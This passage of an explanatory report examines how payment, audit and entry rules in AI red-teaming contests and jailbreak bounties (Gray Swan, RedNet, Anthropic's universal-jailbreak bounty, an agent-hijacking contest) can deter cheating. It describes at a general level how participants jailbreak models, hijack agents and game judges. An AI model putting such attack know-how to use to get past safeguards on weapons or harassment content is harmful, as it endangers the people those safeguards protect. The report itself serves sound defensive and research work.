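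Opentensor also suggested, as future work, planted checks for validators, with penalties that grow as the checks become rarer. If a validator saves $1 by skipping an evaluation and 1% of evaluations are planted checks, the penalty for failing one would have to be about $100.

RedNet, the proposed red-teaming subnet, has a similar plan. According to RedNet's *FAQ*, all validators would re-evaluate 10% of the submissions in each round, and those who repeatedly deviated from the consensus would lose influence. However, like Yuma Consensus, the plan would measure agreement rather than accuracy. Including some attacks with known results would let RedNet test whether validators' scores were correct. The project is still in the "ideation" phase, according to its hackathon entry, HackQuest's *RedNet*.

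## Can payment and entry rules make cheating unprofitable?

Audits make cheating less profitable by catching more of it. An organiser can also change what it pays for, so that cheats gain less even when nobody catches them. If it pays only for the first report of each attack, for example, Mara gains nothing by reporting the same attack again from a second account.

However, every payment rule can be exploited, and none stops a convincing forgery from earning as much as a genuine attack. It's also unclear how much the rules reduce cheating in practice. The most relevant experiment measured which attacks people found under different payment rules, but it didn't measure how many people cheated.

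### Paying for every break

A fixed price per break encourages people to find as many breaks as they can, starting with the easiest, and to split one idea into several breaks. Gray Swan's limit of one break per user, model and behaviour makes splitting harder, but someone with a second account can claim another break for the same model and behaviour.

If failed submissions carry no penalty, it also makes sense to submit anything that might fool the judge. GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade association, ranks participants in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* by their number of successes, each of which two out of three judges must approve. Failed submissions count against a participant only in a tie.

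The AI Cyber Challenge penalised careless submissions directly. In this contest, run by the US military research agency DARPA, AI systems found and fixed software flaws without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, explain that a system lost almost none of its points on a challenge if 90% of its submissions were correct, 6% if half were correct and 13% if 40% were. These figures fit the formula:

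share of points kept = 1 − (share of submissions that are wrong)⁴

The penalty decided second place in the final. Before penalties, a system from the security company Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits' system, but it lost 16.3 points and finished third, 8.7 points behind.

Such a mild penalty may not stop deliberate guessing unless the judge is fairly accurate. Suppose the bakery contest used this formula and Mara had nine real breaks. If she added nine worthless submissions, each with a 10% chance of fooling the judge, she would average about 9.5 breaks' worth of points instead of 9. If each had only a 1% chance, she would average about 8.5.

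Some rewards don't require a break. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, a weekly practice arena, awards 10 points per break but also rewards people for attempting challenges week after week, which a script could do. These rewards are points and recognition rather than cash, but Gray Swan tells participants that a good profile can help them get hired.

According to an announcement on Hugging Face, *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!*, people could improve their chances of winning one of five laptops in Gray Swan's spring 2025 challenge by inviting friends. As with Recall's referral bonus, anyone with a second account could have invited themselves.

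### Paying the first, the fastest or the best

Paying only for the first break, as OpenAI did in its $25,000 biology bounty, makes copies worthless. It also encourages people to rush and makes unfinished attacks more valuable to steal. Most honest participants earn nothing. If ten equally skilled people each do $2,000 worth of work and one of them wins $25,000, they gain an average of $500 each after subtracting the value of their work, but nine of them lose $2,000. When honest work pays less, an organiser needs more audits to make cheating the worse option.

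Speed bonuses favour people who have a script or a stock of old attacks ready when the contest opens. The Proving Ground releases its challenges at 1 p.m. Eastern Time on Wednesdays, so recognising the fastest participants also favours people who are free then. The AI Cyber Challenge had a milder speed incentive, giving full points for an immediate submission and half for one at the last minute.

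For its small DEF CON contest in August 2025, Gray Swan offered four prizes of $250 for attacks that impressed a panel of judges, instead of rewarding speed. Submitting many dull attacks wouldn't help, but the outcome depended on the judges' taste.

Platforms can also keep the prize open to challengers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which more than 500 people tried to hijack AI agents, some of which had extra defences. Each challenge paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt, so a rival could take the prize by finding a shorter one.

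Awarding a single prize for the shortest successful attack gives people a reason to keep improving an attack after it first works, and nobody can collect the prize twice by opening another account. However, a 40-word attack isn't necessarily more dangerous than a 60-word one. Anyone who gets hold of a rival's prompt may be able to win by deleting a word. A participant can also hold back their shortest version until just before the deadline, so that nobody has time to beat it.

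The contest also awarded $14,600 to the seven highest scorers, including $8,000 to the winner. A successful attack scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it used. If the contest added together scores from different challenges, breaking another challenge could add more than 4,500 points, while shortening an attack from 500 tokens to 50 would add only 450.

Nasr and colleagues say the token penalty encouraged people to keep refining their attacks and find innovative solutions, but they didn't compare the results with those of a contest that had no penalty. They also suspected that some participants had sent repeated spam, possibly with a script, but didn't count how many.

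If a contest pays only its top seven performers, the organiser can check each winner thoroughly instead of sampling the work of 500 people. But somebody good enough to win could use a second account to take second place as well, for another $3,500. A single prize removes that incentive but gives beginners little reason to enter.

### Does paying for novelty work?

An organiser who wants varied attacks can pay more for those that differ from earlier ones. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) reports two experiments on this, run in April and July 2025 with 521 and 554 US residents recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The paper is an unfinished draft that elsewhere gives the number of participants as "over 200", so it's unclear how many people the results cover.

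Each participant had three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small language model, and tried to get it to write harassing messages. An OpenAI moderation tool immediately rated each reply for harassment from 0 to 1. The researchers' website also scored each reply's novelty, using text embeddings to measure how much it differed from the most similar earlier reply.

The researchers randomly divided participants into two groups. The control group saw only the harassment score, which determined its bonus. The novelty group saw both scores, and its bonus depended on the two multiplied together.

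In April, novelty scores ran from 0 to 1, so they could only reduce the bonus. The researchers worried that lower pay would discourage people, so in July they used a scale from 1 to 2, which could only increase it. The table shows the bonus for a reply that scored 0.8 for harassment and was halfway up the novelty scale, as a multiple of the basic bonus:

| Group | April | July |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.8 | 0.8 |
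| Novelty | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 |

Paying for novelty backfired. The researchers scored each reply by multiplying harassment by novelty, took the best score from each chat and averaged these for each participant. The novelty group was paid for this combination, yet it scored lower than the control group in both experiments. The replies in its chats were significantly less harassing and barely more novel. The groups sent similar numbers of messages, so lack of effort probably wasn't the reason. The researchers think people struggled to pursue both goals at once.

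The evidence for this is modest. If the bonus made no difference, a gap at least this large in the control group's favour would appear by chance 2.5% of the time in the first experiment and 3.7% in the second. But the researchers had expected the novelty group to do better, and tested for the opposite only after finding no sign of that. Counting equally large gaps in either direction would roughly double the figures, to 5% and 7%.

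The novelty group wrote slightly more varied messages, but the model's replies weren't consistently more varied. Among replies above a minimum level of harassment, those the novelty group received were more novel. This comparison may mislead because the bonus also affected which replies were harassing enough to count.

The draft also reports that paying for novelty gave better value for money in April and worse in July. This is weak evidence of how people behaved, because the payment formulas would produce the same pattern even if both groups had sent identical messages. In the table, the control group earns twice as much as the novelty group for the same reply in April and a third less in July.

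Skilled red-teamers might respond differently from people on Prolific, and the experiments covered only one weak model and one kind of harm. The experiments also didn't test whether people would try to trick the novelty score. Since the score compared the model's replies, a change of subject could look like a new attack. If earlier participants had made the chatbot insult dentists, someone could use the same trick to make it insult plumbers. Early participants also had an advantage, because there were fewer previous replies to compare theirs with.

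Multiplying the two scores at least ensured that harmless nonsense earned no bonus. In RedNet's plan, novelty makes up 40% of a prompt's score. It equals 1 minus the prompt's highest cosine similarity to any earlier prompt, so a reworded attack with a similarity of 0.96 would get only 0.04 for novelty. But a strange prompt that worked once in five runs by luck could get a novelty score close to 1.

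### Similarity checks and expiring rewards

*RedTeam Subnet* (Innerworks, 2024) describes a Bittensor subnet that checks for copies and makes rewards expire. Innerworks, a bot-detection company, launched the subnet to improve bot detection; attacking language models is not its main focus. Miners submit programs that solve security challenges.

Once a day, the subnet scores new programs and compares them with earlier solutions and with others submitted that day. It rejects any program that adds nothing new. Without the same-day comparison, somebody could submit the same program from five accounts before any copy was on record.

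Each solution earns rewards for a limited time, so miners have to keep updating their work. The subnet also withholds half of the available tokens to support the token's price. If a challenge has no valid submissions, the subnet withholds that challenge's whole reward, so nobody can collect it by submitting junk when there is no competition.

The rules are plausible, but there is no evidence that they work. Innerworks doesn't say how many copies the checks have caught, how many honest programs they have rejected or whether the solutions have improved.

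Expiring rewards can also encourage people to hold back their best work. Macrocosmos' *Subnet 1 Current Competitions* describes a data compression contest that pays only the top scorer. The reward falls steadily to zero over ten days, but resets to its full amount when a new submission takes the lead.

Suppose the full reward is $1,000 a day and a miner has found three improvements. Submitting them all at once would earn about $5,000 over ten days. Submitting one every five days would earn about $12,500 over 20 days, if the miner could beat their own score and nobody else took the lead. RedTeam's similarity check might discourage this by rejecting small changes, but then it would also reject small improvements from honest miners.

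### Anthropic's bounty for attacks that work widely

An attack that works on many questions is more worrying than one that works on only one, so an organiser may want to pay more for it. Anthropic has offered bounties for "universal jailbreaks", which get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a subject. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company changed its bounty while testing filters that block dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

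Participants tried to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions. Language models graded the answers against a rubric, a list of details that a harmful answer might contain. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards.

Anthropic made several changes for its two newest filter systems:

- **Access.** Participants had received credits for using Anthropic's models. Anthropic replaced these with access to a specific model that didn't use credits, to make taking part easier and prevent misuse.
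- **Criteria.** It gave participants test questions and rubrics, and explained more clearly what counted as universal.
- **Pay.** It set the maximum reward at $35,000, and paid more for attacks that answered many questions and less for those that answered few. It also added a 5% bonus for each additional answer with at least 75% of the detail an unprotected model would give.
- **Records.** Participants had to document how they developed their attacks and estimate how long it took.

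Cunningham and colleagues say that sharing the questions and rubrics improved the submissions, but this was the organisers' impression. They didn't compare participants who had the rubrics with those who didn't, or measure the effects of the new access or pay rules.

They did measure how often participants found a serious weakness, meaning an attack that answered at least six of the eight questions. Under the old rules, participants found two in 226,000 attempts on one filter system. Under the new rules, they found five in 569,000 attempts on the next system, almost the same rate, and one in 198,000 on the last. Anthropic also changed the filters and half of the questions, so these figures can't show whether the new rules helped.

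Free access can attract people who just want to use the model. The researchers tried to exclude them by counting only people who had more than 5% of their queries blocked. This makes the statistics more accurate but doesn't stop the free use. It could also exclude a very good attacker whose messages rarely triggered the filters.

Paying for attacks that work on many questions makes it hard to win by luck. If an attack had an independent 10% chance of a lucky pass on each question, it would pass six or more of the eight about once in 43,000 tries. But participants knew the questions, so they could tailor a method to them, much as ORO's miners stored answers to public problems. Testing each winning method on a few hidden questions would help expose such tailoring.

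A large reward also doesn't guarantee that the best attackers will take part. Nobody in the bounty found a method that got either of the two newest systems to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the first of these systems, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

### Should participants be allowed to use AI?

Gray Swan relaxed its rules on AI use in 2025. In its spring challenge, it required participants to craft every submission by hand. A June copy of its general rules also banned automated tools for writing or submitting attacks. By August, it allowed Proving Ground participants to use AI to help write attacks, but they still had to send every message themselves. Gray Swan sets additional rules for individual contests, so the Proving Ground's rule may not apply to its 2026 competitions.

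The newer rule is easier to enforce because Gray Swan's servers can record when a message arrives, but not whether Mara or a chatbot wrote it. Sending messages by hand also limits how many attacks each person can send. If Mara pastes in one AI-written attack per minute, she can send 60 an hour, while a script could send thousands.

The case for a complete ban on AI is strongest when a contest is supposed to measure human skill. Macaulay and colleagues, who studied AI in hacking contests, argue that a score stops being evidence of a player's ability if AI did the reasoning. Allowing AI can also favour people with more money. One team reportedly spent about $8,000 on AI at a single event. OtterSec, a security company, complains in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that AI has made these contests "pay-to-win". It has committed $100,000 to keeping them competitive.

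Bans on AI are much easier to enforce in person. At a final run by the UK Cyber Team, players used restricted laptops that blocked copying and pasting. One player still reached an AI feature through a search page, but the organisers detected it by inspecting network traffic. Online, players are much less likely to get caught, and a rarely enforced ban mainly disadvantages those who obey it. Still, RITSEC showed that organisers can disqualify many teams online.

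An organiser who wants to find weaknesses has good reason to allow AI, since real attackers can use it too. The *MAX Authorization Challenge*, held in September 2026, allowed any AI, agent or script. Participants developed their attacks on their own computers, then proved them manually on the organiser's server. This gave the organiser evidence from its own server without encouraging participants to flood it with scripts.

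Allowing both people and automated tools may also uncover more attacks. Nasr and colleagues compared human participants with an automated search on 29 combinations of tasks, models and defences. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the automated search succeeded on 69%. But only three people tried all 29. One succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated search. AI has improved a great deal since that 2025 comparison, so automated attackers may do much better now.

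A third option is to give people and AI separate competitions. KalmarCTF, a hacking contest, had a separate scoreboard for players who said they weren't using AI, but the scoreboard had no prizes. Macaulay and colleagues interviewed a player who said that a human-only division at another event attracted little interest because it offered no reward. Prizes would attract more people, but they would also give some of them a reason to use AI secretly.

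The AI Cyber Challenge avoided this problem because every competitor was an AI system. DARPA also reduced the advantage of having more money by giving each of the seven finalists a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. No team used its full budget. Even so, the scores didn't cleanly measure how well the systems found and fixed flaws. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to crashes and other reliability problems.

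Macaulay and colleagues recommend that organisers decide what a contest is for, then choose rules to match. They interviewed only three people and haven't tested their recommendations in a live contest, but the basic advice is sound.

A platform that wants to find vulnerabilities mostly needs to know whether an attack works, is new and matters. Even if Mara's chatbot wrote the review, the bakery's assistant still has a flaw that needs fixing. The platform can reasonably let people use AI and focus on keeping out duplicates and junk.

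A platform that wants to measure human skill needs to know what Mara can do herself, so an AI-written review would give a false result even if it produced the voucher every time. Gray Swan wanted to measure "skill uplift" in its *machine in the middle* contest, so it required participants to complete a survey to be eligible for prizes. Participants who secretly used AI could make people look more skilled than they are in a study like that. Scripts can have the opposite effect because they add many failed attempts.

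Some contests aim both to collect attacks and to find skilled people. Gray Swan's spring 2025 challenge collected attacks on AI agents and promised fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute to the ten people with the most breaks. A contest like this could pay for attacks found with any tool, then use a supervised round without AI assistance to decide who gets an interview.
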